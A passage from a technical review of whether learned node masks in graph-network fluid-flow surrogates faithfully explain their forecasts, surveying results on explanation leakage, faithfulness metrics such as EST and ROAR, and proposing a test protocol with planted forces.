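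If a surrogate behaves like GraphCast in this respect, the places where it errs may overlap more than they should with the places it relies on. It could forecast a place badly because it relies on conditions there and neglects those upstream. A mask over that place might then be faithful to the model but would be a poor guide to what drives the real flow.

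## Does building the mask into the model make it faithful?

Training a mask along with the forecast doesn't guarantee that the mask shows what the forecast depends on. Raut and colleagues argue that it does, but their argument only works if the forecast has to go through the masked nodes, and in their model it doesn't. Other researchers have found explanations unrelated to the model's decisions even in networks where the prediction must go through the explanation.

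### The argument for built-in masks

Raut and colleagues object to post-hoc explainers because they are applied to a finished model, so nothing during training ties the explanation to the prediction. They prefer to train both on the same loss, "guaranteeing that whatever the model marks as 'important' is influential for prediction". The reasoning seems to be that if a selection step inside the model picks useless nodes, the forecast gets worse, the loss rises, and training changes the selection, whereas a post-hoc explainer can be wrong without making any forecast worse.

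This would be a good reason to expect some connection if the selected nodes held everything the forecast could use. The 2023 autoencoder came close, since its decoder received only the features at the kept nodes, but the forecasting models can also use information outside the selected nodes.

The masks are post-hoc explanations of the frozen baseline, which is exactly what Raut and colleagues object to. The module's loss also includes a budget term, which can reward selecting a node even if that makes the forecast worse.

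The bypass weakens the argument further. Suppose a node's forecast is the sum of the features at two nodes, one masked and one not. The bypass delivers 6 from the unmasked node and 1 from the masked node, and the module adds 0.5 at the masked node, for a forecast of 7.5. The unmasked node contributes 6 of the 7.5, but only the masked node appears in the explanation. Training on the forecast loss is a reason to think that the extra 0.5 was useful, but not that masked nodes matter more than the others.

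Training doesn't ensure that the masked nodes receive any useful processing. A module that had learned to output only zeros would still mark one node in sixteen. The measured errors rule out this possibility for the single-mask model, but not for FIGNN, because its second stack of trainable layers could account for any difference from the baseline.

The masked nodes also hold information from elsewhere, because both models select nodes after message passing. For example, if three nodes in a row have input velocities 0, 0 and 9, and a layer replaces each value with the average of the node and its neighbours, the middle node's value becomes 3. If the model selects the middle node, the mask marks a place where the input velocity was zero, although the information came from the node on its right.

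This matters much more for scattered masks than for solid ones. On a square mesh, two rounds of message passing bring each node information from 13 nodes, including itself. A solid mask of 36 by 36 nodes would then hold information from 1,588 nodes, only 23% more than the 1,296 it marks. In the atmosphere model, each node exchanges messages with about ten others, so 288 scattered nodes could hold information from up to about 3,200 of the 4,608 nodes after a single round. The coarse grids extend the reach further in both models.

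Finally, one baseline can have many masks. The scattered and banded atmospheric masks, for five values of λ, all belong to the same frozen baseline and atmospheric state. The baseline depends on the same nodes in all five cases, so at most one set of masks could mark the nodes it depends on most. The training doesn't identify which set that would be.

### Which model does the mask explain?

The five sets of masks don't contradict each other if each mask explains only its own augmented model. This is a fair defense of the method, since every value of λ produces a model with different weights, and different models can depend on different nodes. But the method then loses much of its appeal, because an engineer could not learn how an existing surrogate works by attaching the module to it.

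In the single-mask model, the mask is still a faithful record of exactly where the added layers act, because any change the module makes to the forecast starts at the masked nodes. An engineer can use it to see where the module is correcting the baseline (or, at a large λ, adding errors to it). But this faithfulness holds by construction, even for an untrained module, and it doesn't cover anything the baseline does by itself.

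FIGNN's masks don't have even this property, because they record only where the first stack of added layers acts.

### A digit encoded in the choice of pixel

Removing the bypass, so that the model predicts only from what it selects, isn't enough to make the mask faithful. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this for pairs of networks that are trained together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the answer from those features alone.

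L2X, one such method, was trained on images of handwritten digits, with a selector that could pass only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit. The selector classified the digit from the full image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. For instance, it could pick one pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 8, and the predictor would only have to learn which pixel stands for which digit. The selection is influential, as the argument for built-in explanations requires, because the prediction depends on it completely. But the pixel doesn't show anything about the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

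Their first lemma shows that this kind of code is the best solution to the training problem. It assumes that the input fully determines the answer, that the number of features, D, is at least the number of possible answers, K, and that the loss includes a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. Under these conditions, the optimal selector never picks more than one feature. A selector that picks at most one can produce D + 1 patterns, including the empty one, so every answer can have its own pattern and the predictor can always be right. Selecting more features increases the penalty without improving the predictions. For the digits, there are 785 patterns and only ten answers.

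Jethani and colleagues also built an evaluator, EVAL-X, to detect such codes. It is a separate network trained on images in which each pixel is hidden with probability one-half, regardless of what the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels then contains no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the values of the visible ones. The researchers then give it the pixels that a selector picked. If the values of those pixels support the answer, the evaluator should reach that answer too.

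| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When L2X's selections were evaluated with EVAL-X, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A new predictor trained on the selected pixels would not have revealed the problem, because it could also have learned the selector's code. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector.

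EVAL-X is a single network that has to handle every possible selection of features, which is difficult. On a problem with only eleven features, Jethani and colleagues compared it with 2,048 separate networks, one for each subset of features, and found only small differences. This check would not be feasible with thousands of mesh nodes.

### Hidden switches in numerical predictions

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) proved in *Hide&Seek* that a leak similar to the ten-digit code can also occur when the output is a number, such as a velocity. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. The temperature matters every day, because it determines which sales count.

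However, the model only needs to distinguish warm days from cold ones. The selector can therefore leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn to treat a missing temperature as a sign of a warm day. The prediction is just as good and uses one fewer feature, so the loss is lower. But the explanation for every warm day omits a variable that the prediction depended on.

Ellinson and colleagues call such a variable a switch. Their proof covers any variable that affects the outcome only through the range it falls in, as long as the loss penalizes each selected feature and the program replaces hidden values with a fixed number such as zero. The selector can then leave out the switch at least as often as the switch falls in its most common range. For a variable that is equally likely to be positive or negative, this means half the time.

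The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. In tests with a switch of this kind, however, INVASE included the switch in about 51% of its explanations, almost exactly what the proof would predict, and L2X included it in about 58%.

Ellinson and colleagues fix this by replacing hidden values with random draws from the variable's own distribution. A replaced temperature then looks like any other temperature, so the predictor can't treat it as a signal. A model trained this way identified the switch in a median of 100% of cases. Ruling out leaks completely would require random values that fit the visible ones. They instead drew each variable independently, which is much simpler, and the leak did not reappear even when every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.9.

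A flow field would be a harder test, because neighbouring nodes in a smooth stream have nearly equal velocities and a network could easily learn to recognise a random value as a replacement. The method also has trouble with correlated variables even without a leak. On credit-card data with a switch, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

### Self-explaining graph networks

The models most similar to budget-mask models in this literature are self-explaining graph networks for classification, in which an extractor picks part of a graph and a classifier predicts a label from that part alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, showed that several well-known designs can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations that are unrelated to how they predict the label.

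In their simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if blue has the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to translate violet into "more blue". Its predictions are always right, but a user would conclude that the model bases its answer on the green and violet nodes.

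The theorem covers five published designs. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, and that every graph contains the same set of single nodes, one for each label, which Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set. Each design can then minimise its expected loss by using one anchor node as the whole explanation. The predictions are perfect and no smaller explanation is allowed, so both the accuracy loss and the size penalty are as low as possible. A second theorem extends this to larger pieces that needn't appear in every graph. Uninformative pieces can do at least as well as the real evidence, provided they are no bigger.

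A theorem about the best possible loss doesn't show what training will find, so the researchers trained three designs (GSAT, SMGNN and DIR) in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. The data included the coloured nodes, handwritten digits converted into graphs of small image regions, and short texts labelled by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop added. The last column gives the share of explanations that the researchers' new test, described below, rejected as unfaithful.

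| Data | Design | Accuracy | Typical explanation | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 87% |
| Coloured nodes | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background regions | 99.5% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit itself | 2% |
| Texts | DIR, keeping 10% | 82.5% | Punctuation and filler words | 50% |
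| Texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4% |

SMGNN picked sensible words in the texts but irrelevant background in the digits. Ordinary training can therefore produce either kind of explanation, and accuracy does not help tell them apart.

DIR is the most relevant design for budget masks because it keeps a fixed share of the nodes, as a reduction factor (RF) does. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, but it still failed. In the standard training runs, it kept 50% of the nodes for the coloured graphs and 60% for the texts. Reducing these shares to 1% and 10%, respectively, lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, but the explanations became green and violet nodes for the graphs and punctuation for the texts. A budget mask at RF 16 keeps about 6%.

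### A stricter test for explanations

Azzolin and colleagues also tested whether existing faithfulness metrics would detect such explanations. They trained models to highlight irrelevant nodes, so that the explanations were certainly wrong, and counted how many each metric rejected. A higher score is therefore better.

On the coloured nodes, a metric that randomly deletes edges outside the explanation rejected at most 11%, and one that swaps everything outside the explanation for part of another graph rejected at most 3%. Both rejected about 99% on the digits, so a metric that works well on one problem may be nearly useless on another.

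Deleting edges fails because it doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. The swap fails because it uses a graph with the same label, so the majority stays the same. Keeping only the explanation can fail too. If only the green node remains, the red and blue counts tie at zero, and the extractor treats the tie as "not more blue" and picks green again.

Their replacement is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation R and removes various combinations of the other nodes and edges, then records the largest change in the prediction. If F is the complete model and G the original graph,

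$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(F(G),F(G')\big)$$

where G′ is any graph that contains the explanation and is itself contained in G, and d measures the difference between two predictions. If the explanation really is sufficient, no removal should change the prediction. In practice, nobody can try every combination, so the program tries 50 random ones for each graph. With that number, EST rejected between 48% and 100% of the deliberately wrong explanations, depending on the data and the design. With 1,000 combinations, its rate for one design on the coloured nodes rose from about half to about 65%.

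EST tends to reject too many explanations, because a partly deleted graph may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. It also fails to reject explanations that contain all the relevant nodes along with many irrelevant ones, since nothing outside them affects the prediction.

### The smallest explanation is not always informative

Removing the hidden codes wouldn't solve everything. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for self-explaining networks with perfect accuracy, all-or-nothing scores and a classifier that is right about any graph, the usual losses are lowest for "trivial explanations". These are the smallest parts of a graph that still get the whole graph's label when the classifier receives them alone.

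For some tasks this is what a user would want. If the label depends on whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms, the smallest sufficient part is that group, and adding the rest of the molecule back never changes the label.

On other tasks, someone who sees only the explanations can't tell which rule the classifier follows. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has at least one edge, and another whether every node has an edge. The trivial explanation is any single edge when both classifiers give a positive answer, and any single node when both give a negative one.

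Trivial explanations can also score zero for faithfulness. When the task is to decide whether a graph has at least one edge, an explanation might highlight a single edge. If the graph has several edges, deleting the highlighted one doesn't change the answer, so that edge wasn't necessary. Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity in a score that is zero whenever either is zero.

### Explanations that change on a second pass

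Self-explaining graph networks often give a different explanation when they receive only the part of the graph they have just highlighted, though presumably the explanation should stay the same. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to message passing. The network scores an edge using features that already contain information from its surroundings, and the second pass weakens or removes some of those surroundings. The scores can therefore change even when the network's weights are fixed.

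Edges that matter for the answer usually keep their scores, while the scores of many unimportant edges change. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal of their own, while the scores of others depend on context. The pressure for small explanations affects how many edges get a stable signal. On a synthetic benchmark, they found that under moderate pressure, the important edges stayed stable and accuracy was 95% to 97%. Under the strongest pressure, even the scores of important edges depended on context, and accuracy fell to 81%.

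They use the instability to clean up explanations. If an edge scores $m_1$ on the first pass and $m_2$ on the second, its corrected score is

$$\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.36, and falls behind an edge that scores 0.7 both times. This takes one extra pass and no retraining. But a stable score isn't necessarily a faithful one. The extractor that signals the majority with a green or violet node could pick the same node every time.

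### From classifiers to forecasts with a bypass

The proofs about hidden codes don't apply to budget masks. They concern predictors that receive only the selected features, where leaking information through the selection helps because smaller selections are penalized less. A budget-mask model receives every node's features through the bypass, and the reduction factor fixes the size of the mask. A hidden code would therefore do little to lower the training loss, since the model already has any information the code could carry.

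A mask could not encode a whole forecast. Choosing 1,284 of 20,540 nodes can convey about 6,900 bits, while the step-flow forecast consists of 41,080 numbers, which leaves about a sixth of a bit per number. By comparison, identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes only 3.3 bits in total. A mask might still encode a few general facts, such as whether the Reynolds number is high or low. This would be more of a concern for the autoencoder, which has no bypass.

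But the bypass that makes a code unnecessary also means that the mask can't be sufficient for the forecast, whereas the part highlighted by a self-explaining classifier could contain everything that matters. A budget-mask model's program adds the predicted change to the current velocity, so changing the velocity at an unmasked node will almost always change the forecast there. EST, adapted to forecasts, would reject nearly every mask for this reason alone.

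The finding that different models can share all their explanations does carry over, and in a stronger form. The budget mask for a given snapshot depends only on the frozen baseline and the projection vector. Two augmented models that share both will mark the same nodes in every snapshot, even if their other added layers differ and they produce different forecasts. In the single-mask model, over a million trained parameters can therefore change without affecting the mask for a given input.

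Self-inconsistency should carry over too, because it comes from message passing, not classification. Altering the message flow outside a budget mask changes the features inside it and may change which nodes rank highest.

To meet the conditions of Raut and colleagues' argument, a surrogate would have to select nodes from the raw velocities, before any message passing, and forecast from those nodes alone. It would also need replacement values that its later layers couldn't recognise as replacements. Such a model would probably forecast much less accurately with fifteen-sixteenths of the velocities missing, and it couldn't be added to an existing surrogate.

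## Which tests would show whether a budget mask is faithful?

Neither Barwey and colleagues nor Raut and colleagues tested whether their masks are faithful. Several tests of faithfulness exist for image and graph classifiers, and most would also work on a mesh forecast, though each can give the wrong answer.

### Changing the velocities at the masked nodes

The simplest test needs only a trained model. Take a snapshot x and its mask M, replace the velocities at the masked nodes with other values r, and run the forecast F again. If D is the sum of the squared differences between two forecasts over the whole mesh, then

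$$N(M)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[D\big(F(x),F(x_{M\leftarrow r})\big)\big]\qquad\qquad S(M)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[D\big(F(x),F(x_{\bar M\leftarrow r})\big)\big]$$

Here $x_{M\leftarrow r}$ is the snapshot after the replacement, $\bar M$ is the set of unmasked nodes, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over many choices of r. N tests necessity by measuring how much the forecast changes without the masked velocities. S tests sufficiency by measuring how much it changes when only the masked velocities are left. A faithful mask has a large N and a small S. These formulas are adapted from the definitions for graph classifiers in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025).

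N and S need a baseline, so the tester also computes them for random masks of the same size and shape. A mask passes if its N is well above the random masks' average N and its S is well below their average S. If N is about average, the forecast depends no more on the marked nodes than on any others. Neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, so the ten test runs of the step flow should count as ten independent comparisons, not 4,190.

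At RF 16, the sufficiency test replaces fifteen-sixteenths of the velocities. Almost any surrogate would produce a useless forecast after that, no matter which nodes kept their original velocities, so the necessity test is likely to be more informative.

The module chooses its mask from the current velocities, so changing them can also move the mask. The tester should therefore keep the original mask fixed. Otherwise, a large change in the forecast might come from the module working on different nodes rather than from the missing velocities. The tester should also run the frozen baseline without the module, treating the mask only as a region of the mesh. Only this run tests whether the mask explains the engineer's original surrogate.

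### The choice of replacement values

The result can depend heavily on what r is. In the earlier pipe example, the model copies each temperature one cell to the right, and all the error is at cell 4. The current temperatures are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. This table shows N for a mask on each cell, using three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 4 relative to the average |
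|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| The average temperature, 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The current value plus 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.25 |

The model treats cells 1 to 4 identically, and the water in cell 5 leaves the pipe. Yet the mask on cell 4 looks either slightly better than average or almost irrelevant, depending on the replacement. Replacing temperatures with zero favours cells with high temperatures, while replacing them with the average favours cells with unusual ones. Only changing each cell by the same small amount shows that the forecast is equally sensitive to the first four.

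Replacements in a real flow can also be unnatural. A patch of zero velocity in a fast stream has a sharp edge and violates conservation of mass. The network has never received such an input, so its forecast may change because of the edge rather than the loss of the velocities inside. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three kinds of replacement: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining inputs, and values drawn to fit the remaining inputs. The last two are equivalent only if the inputs are independent, and velocities at neighbouring nodes are not.

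For the step flow, a tester could replace the masked velocities with those from another snapshot of the same run. The flow inside the patch would look natural, but the patch would have a seam around it. Values generated to fit the surrounding flow would avoid the seam, but they could restore much of the information the tester meant to remove, especially in small patches.

A small random change to each velocity avoids both problems. Barwey and colleagues trained their network with noise added to its inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 after standardisation, so changes of this size would resemble its training data. But such changes measure sensitivity, not the effect of removing a velocity, and the training may have made the network dampen them.

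Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three replacements on images, sounds and brain recordings: zeros, values interpolated from neighbouring inputs, and adversarial values, which are small changes calculated to increase the model's loss. For each of six kinds of input, they recorded which explanation method scored as most faithful under each replacement. Zeros and interpolation gave the same method in four cases, while adversarial values gave a different method from both in all six.

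Hsieh and colleagues also tested the replacement procedures by ranking the inputs at random. With a random ranking, removing the top-ranked inputs first should do no more damage than removing the bottom-ranked ones first, so any consistent gap comes from the replacement procedure. In their experiments, adversarial values generally had the smallest gap. Adversarial values also gave the most consistent rankings of explanation methods in 30 of 48 settings, though Hsieh and colleagues note that consistency doesn't rule out bias.

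The random-ranking check would work just as well on a mesh. Adversarial values seem riskier for budget masks, because they are designed to make the model fail. They might have their largest effect where the forecast is already fragile, which would again confuse dependence with error. A tester could instead use small random changes, velocities from other snapshots and node averages, and accept a result only if all three agree.

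### Deletion and insertion curves

The necessity test changes all the masked nodes at once. A deletion curve shows the effect of replacing inputs a few at a time, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the original values in the same order.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) applies both curves to a learned mask for images. One network draws the mask, random noise with the image's own mean and spread fills the unselected pixels, and a second network classifies the result. Because the classifier was trained on noise-filled images as well as complete ones, the test is fairer than it would be for an ordinary network.

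On insertion, where higher is better, the masks averaged 57.46% over 500 images, compared with 57.20% for an occlusion map, which records how much the prediction changes when a small patch covers each part of the image. On deletion, where lower is better, the masks scored 16.01% and the occlusion map 18.66%. The insertion scores are nearly tied, and the comparison doesn't include random masks of the same shape.

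Formby and colleagues claim only that their masks identify features sufficient for a prediction, not every feature that contributed to it. Even this claim needs a check like EVAL-X, because the network that produces the mask receives the whole image and could encode the answer in the mask's shape.

A budget-mask model scores every node, so a tester can produce the same curves for a forecast. The tester could compare the model's ranking with a random order of patches and with a ranking by velocity gradient. The curves would also test the mask's cut-off. If the change in the forecast levels off after the first sixteenth of the nodes, the mask contains most of what matters to the forecast. If the change keeps growing at the same rate, the cut-off reflects only the chosen reduction factor.

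### Retraining without the masked inputs

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach as RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took the pixels that an explanation method marked as important, replaced them with an average colour in every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. The more the accuracy fell, the better the method had identified informative pixels.

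A control experiment for ROAR showed why retraining can matter. A network classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images degraded in this way still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, not from lost information. In the ROAR tests, several popular explanation methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat random choice.

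ROAR is still widely used, but a good score has since become much weaker evidence. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose paper appeared in an updated version at an ICML workshop in 2026, showed that the score depends on the mask's shape. They removed random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs and retrained the network each time:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
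|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither mask contains any information about the network, but the rectangle would get a much better ROAR score. This is because a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing block. Song and colleagues then blurred real explanation maps. Blurring can't add information about a model, yet the ROAR score improved in 150 of 162 comparisons. The score on ROAD, a later variant that fills the removed pixels by noisy interpolation, improved in 154 of 162.

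Budget masks on the step flow form solid patches, so scattered random nodes are far too easy a comparison. A better control starts from random nodes and adds neighbours until each patch is as large as one in the original mask. Some of these control patches should also be confined to the area behind the step, because almost any patch there may matter more than one in the smooth stream. Masks from other moments of the same run are an even stricter control, because they have realistic shapes and positions but don't match the current vortices.

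To apply ROAR to a surrogate, a researcher would replace the masked velocities in every snapshot and train a new baseline. If its error rises more than when the control patches are replaced, the masked nodes hold information that is hard to recover from elsewhere. This is better evidence about the flow than about the original surrogate, because the new one may work differently. Song and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the best score goes to a map that always marks the most informative input, whatever the model does.

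ROAR can also miss real information. Budget masks follow the vortices, so the new network may be able to locate the vortices from the shape of the hole, even without their velocities. Repeated training also takes a lot of compute, so ROAR should probably supplement the necessity test.

### Disagreement among faithfulness scores

Even without retraining, two reasonable scores can rank the same explanations differently. Azzolin and colleagues measured sufficiency for three graph classifiers in two ways. The "swap" score replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph and also deletes random edges. The "deletion" score only deletes a set number of edges outside the explanation. Higher is better here because they rescaled the scores:

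| Classifier | Swap, familiar graphs | Deletion, familiar graphs | Swap, unfamiliar graphs | Deletion, unfamiliar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

LECI leads GSAT on familiar graphs under the swap score but trails it under the deletion score. On unfamiliar graphs, CIGA loses its lead to LECI. Some of these reversals could be noise, since the scores varied by 1 to 9 points between training runs. But the researchers also prove that, for some models and graphs, changing the allowed replacements can shift a score by up to its full range.

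A common necessity score deletes each highlighted edge with the same probability, so padding an explanation with irrelevant edges doesn't lower the score. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this score rose from 18 to 21. Their alternative score, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34.

The same fault would distort comparisons between reduction factors (RF). Suppose the step-flow forecast relies on 1,000 nodes, and the masks at RF 16 and RF 4 both contain all of them. Changing half of each mask would change about 500 important nodes in both cases, so the masks would look equally selective. Changing 500 nodes in each mask instead would change about 390 important ones at RF 16 but only about 97 at RF 4, correctly showing that the larger RF 4 mask is less selective.

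A perfect faithfulness score isn't a sensible goal either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for graph networks whose layers preserve all the information they receive, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's label is everything whose messages can reach that node. On a mesh with coarse grids, that could be most of the channel. A useful mask has to leave out some weak influences. Anyone publishing a score should therefore also report the replacement values, the number of nodes changed and how they measured the change in the forecast.

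### The same output through different internal features

All these tests compare outputs, but a network can produce the same output in more than one way. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, wrote a program that searches directly for the image map with the best insertion score. For one ImageNet classifier, it reached 0.729, while the existing methods they tested scored at most 0.487. But the maps it found looked like noise. When given all-black images, the program still produced a map for 93% to 98% of them, depending on the classifier.

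They then compared the classifier's internal activations on the original images with those on the images altered using the maps. The mean squared difference was 3.6 for the unrestricted search and 0.5 for a version that had to keep the activations similar. In the high-scoring maps, combinations of pixels apparently led to the right label through different internal features.

Similar activations only roughly indicate similar computation. Another restricted version reduced the difference to about 1.0, but it still produced maps for 95% of the black images on the same classifier.

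No one optimises budget masks for insertion scores, so this failure is less likely. A tester can still record the features after each message-passing layer and check whether they stay similar when the forecast does. If changing the velocities outside the mask leaves the forecast the same but makes the features at the masked nodes very different, the mask hasn't captured the original computation.

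The single-mask model also allows a more direct check of what the added layers do. Setting the module's output to zero restores the frozen baseline, so the difference between the forecasts with and without the module is exactly what it contributed. In FIGNN, the tester should switch off the added layers on the masked nodes separately from the stack on the full mesh. If the forecast barely changes without the layers on the masked nodes, the mask describes a part of the model that has almost no effect on the forecast.

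### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomizing a network's weights all at once, layer by layer, or in one layer only, and comparing the explanation maps from before and after. For a model that computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

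Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were independent of the model's parameters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that in some cases a numerical measure distinguished maps that looked nearly the same to a person.

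*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned how much a failure proves, because it found that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects and networks trained to answer questions about different objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test.

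Researchers still use the test. Zhang and Mcmillan included it, as did *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The latter found little similarity between maps before and after randomisation and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong places.

The standard randomisation test would be too easy for a budget mask to pass. The projection vector p matches particular directions in the baseline's features, and randomising the weights scrambles those directions, so the mask would change even if it had never explained anything. The mask module therefore has to be retrained on the randomised baseline.

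### A protocol for budget masks

The first step is to score each mask on the frozen baseline's error, using the solver's next snapshot. If $e_i^0$ is the baseline's squared error at node i, the score is

$$B_0=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}e_i^0}{\sum_i e_i^0}$$

Unlike the budget in the training loss, this score doesn't rise when the module inflates its own errors. A good error indicator should also beat a fixed map of average errors and a velocity-gradient rule.

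The next test gives the trained module different nodes at inference, such as the lowest-scoring ones or random patches. Each substitute should get the gate value of the node it replaces, because low-scoring nodes can have negative scores, and the gate would then reverse the signs of their features. If, for example, the baseline's error is 10, the augmented model's is 8, and the error with substituted nodes is 9.5, the substitution has removed three-quarters of the module's improvement. This calculation works best for models trained with λ = 0, because the budget term can cancel the improvement.

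A large loss may only mean that the module has never processed such nodes, so a second version of the test should train new modules on random patches or other simple masks chosen by fixed rules. If the new modules forecast as well as the original, the learned selection adds nothing to accuracy. If they do worse, the original mask marks places where extra processing is useful, but this still doesn't show which velocities the baseline depends on.

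The tester should also refit the module from perhaps ten random seeds, retraining the baseline for some of them. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of marked nodes that two masks have in common. At RF 16, random masks would share about 6%. But if every mask falls within the same quarter of the mesh, the expected overlap is 25%, so the fitted masks should be compared with random masks drawn from that quarter.

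Another test would refit the mask to the randomised baseline, which would keep random weights in the encoder and message-passing layers but need a normally trained decoder. Without this training, the forecast would be little more than noise, and the mask could change just because the errors had moved. If the refitted mask still marks the same nodes, it probably reflects patterns in the flow that almost any network would pick up, not something the trained baseline learned. Such a mask could still be a good warning of errors.

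### A planted force with a known answer

None of these tests provides a correct mask for comparison. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by making artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking looked good, because the model's accuracy fell quickly when they removed useless features. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the informative ones.

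A researcher could do the same for a surrogate by adding artificial forces to a simulation. The simulation should use a simple equation in which disturbances travel at a known speed, because in an incompressible flow a force would affect the pressure everywhere at once. It would have three marked areas:

- **Control patch C:** at every step, the solver reads the velocity here.
- **Response patch D:** the solver applies a push here in proportion to the velocity at C. The two patches are far enough apart that no other influence can travel between them in one step, but close enough for the network's messages.
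- **Hidden patch H:** the solver applies a push of random strength here, drawn afresh at every step and absent from the network's inputs.

A model can forecast D accurately only if it uses the velocity at C. It can't forecast the random push at H, so most of its error will be at H. After training, the researcher changes the velocity at C and checks that the forecast at D changes, because the mask can't be tested on a model that never learned the link.

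A mask that marks H but not C is an error indicator. One that marks C identifies an input the forecast depends on, even though the model makes little error there. Since the budget term rewards marking H but not C, a budget mask should mostly miss C. The experiment should be repeated with the patches in different places, because a mask that can cover more than H could include C by chance.

A miss at H would be harder to interpret because Barwey and colleagues' network doesn't receive absolute positions. The module would have to identify H from the disturbance left by earlier pushes, and it might fail if that disturbance is weak.

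### Error indicator or explanation?

The two claims need different evidence:

| Test | Result that supports "error indicator" | Result that supports "explanation" |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the baseline's error | Beats a fixed map and a gradient rule | None |
| Change the masked velocities | None | Forecast changes more than with similar patches nearby, for every reasonable replacement |
| Substitute other nodes in the module | None | Forecast gets worse, but this explains only the added layers |
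| Refit from independent seeds | Masks capture similar shares of the baseline's error | Masks mark largely the same nodes |
| Refit on random weights | None | Mask changes substantially |
| Plant known forces | Mask marks H | Mask marks C |

The results in the "explanation" column aren't equally strong evidence. Agreement between seeds and sensitivity to the weights are minimum requirements, and a mask could meet both while marking nodes that hardly affect the forecast. The response to changed velocities and the result for the planted control patch are decisive. If changing the masked velocities in the frozen baseline has no more effect than changing similar patches nearby, the mask doesn't explain the baseline, regardless of the other results.

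A mask can also be a good error indicator without marking the same nodes every time. If several nodes have almost equal errors, masks from different seeds may mark different nodes and still capture the same share of the error. This disagreement would be a problem for an explanation unless changing either set of nodes had the same effect on the forecast.

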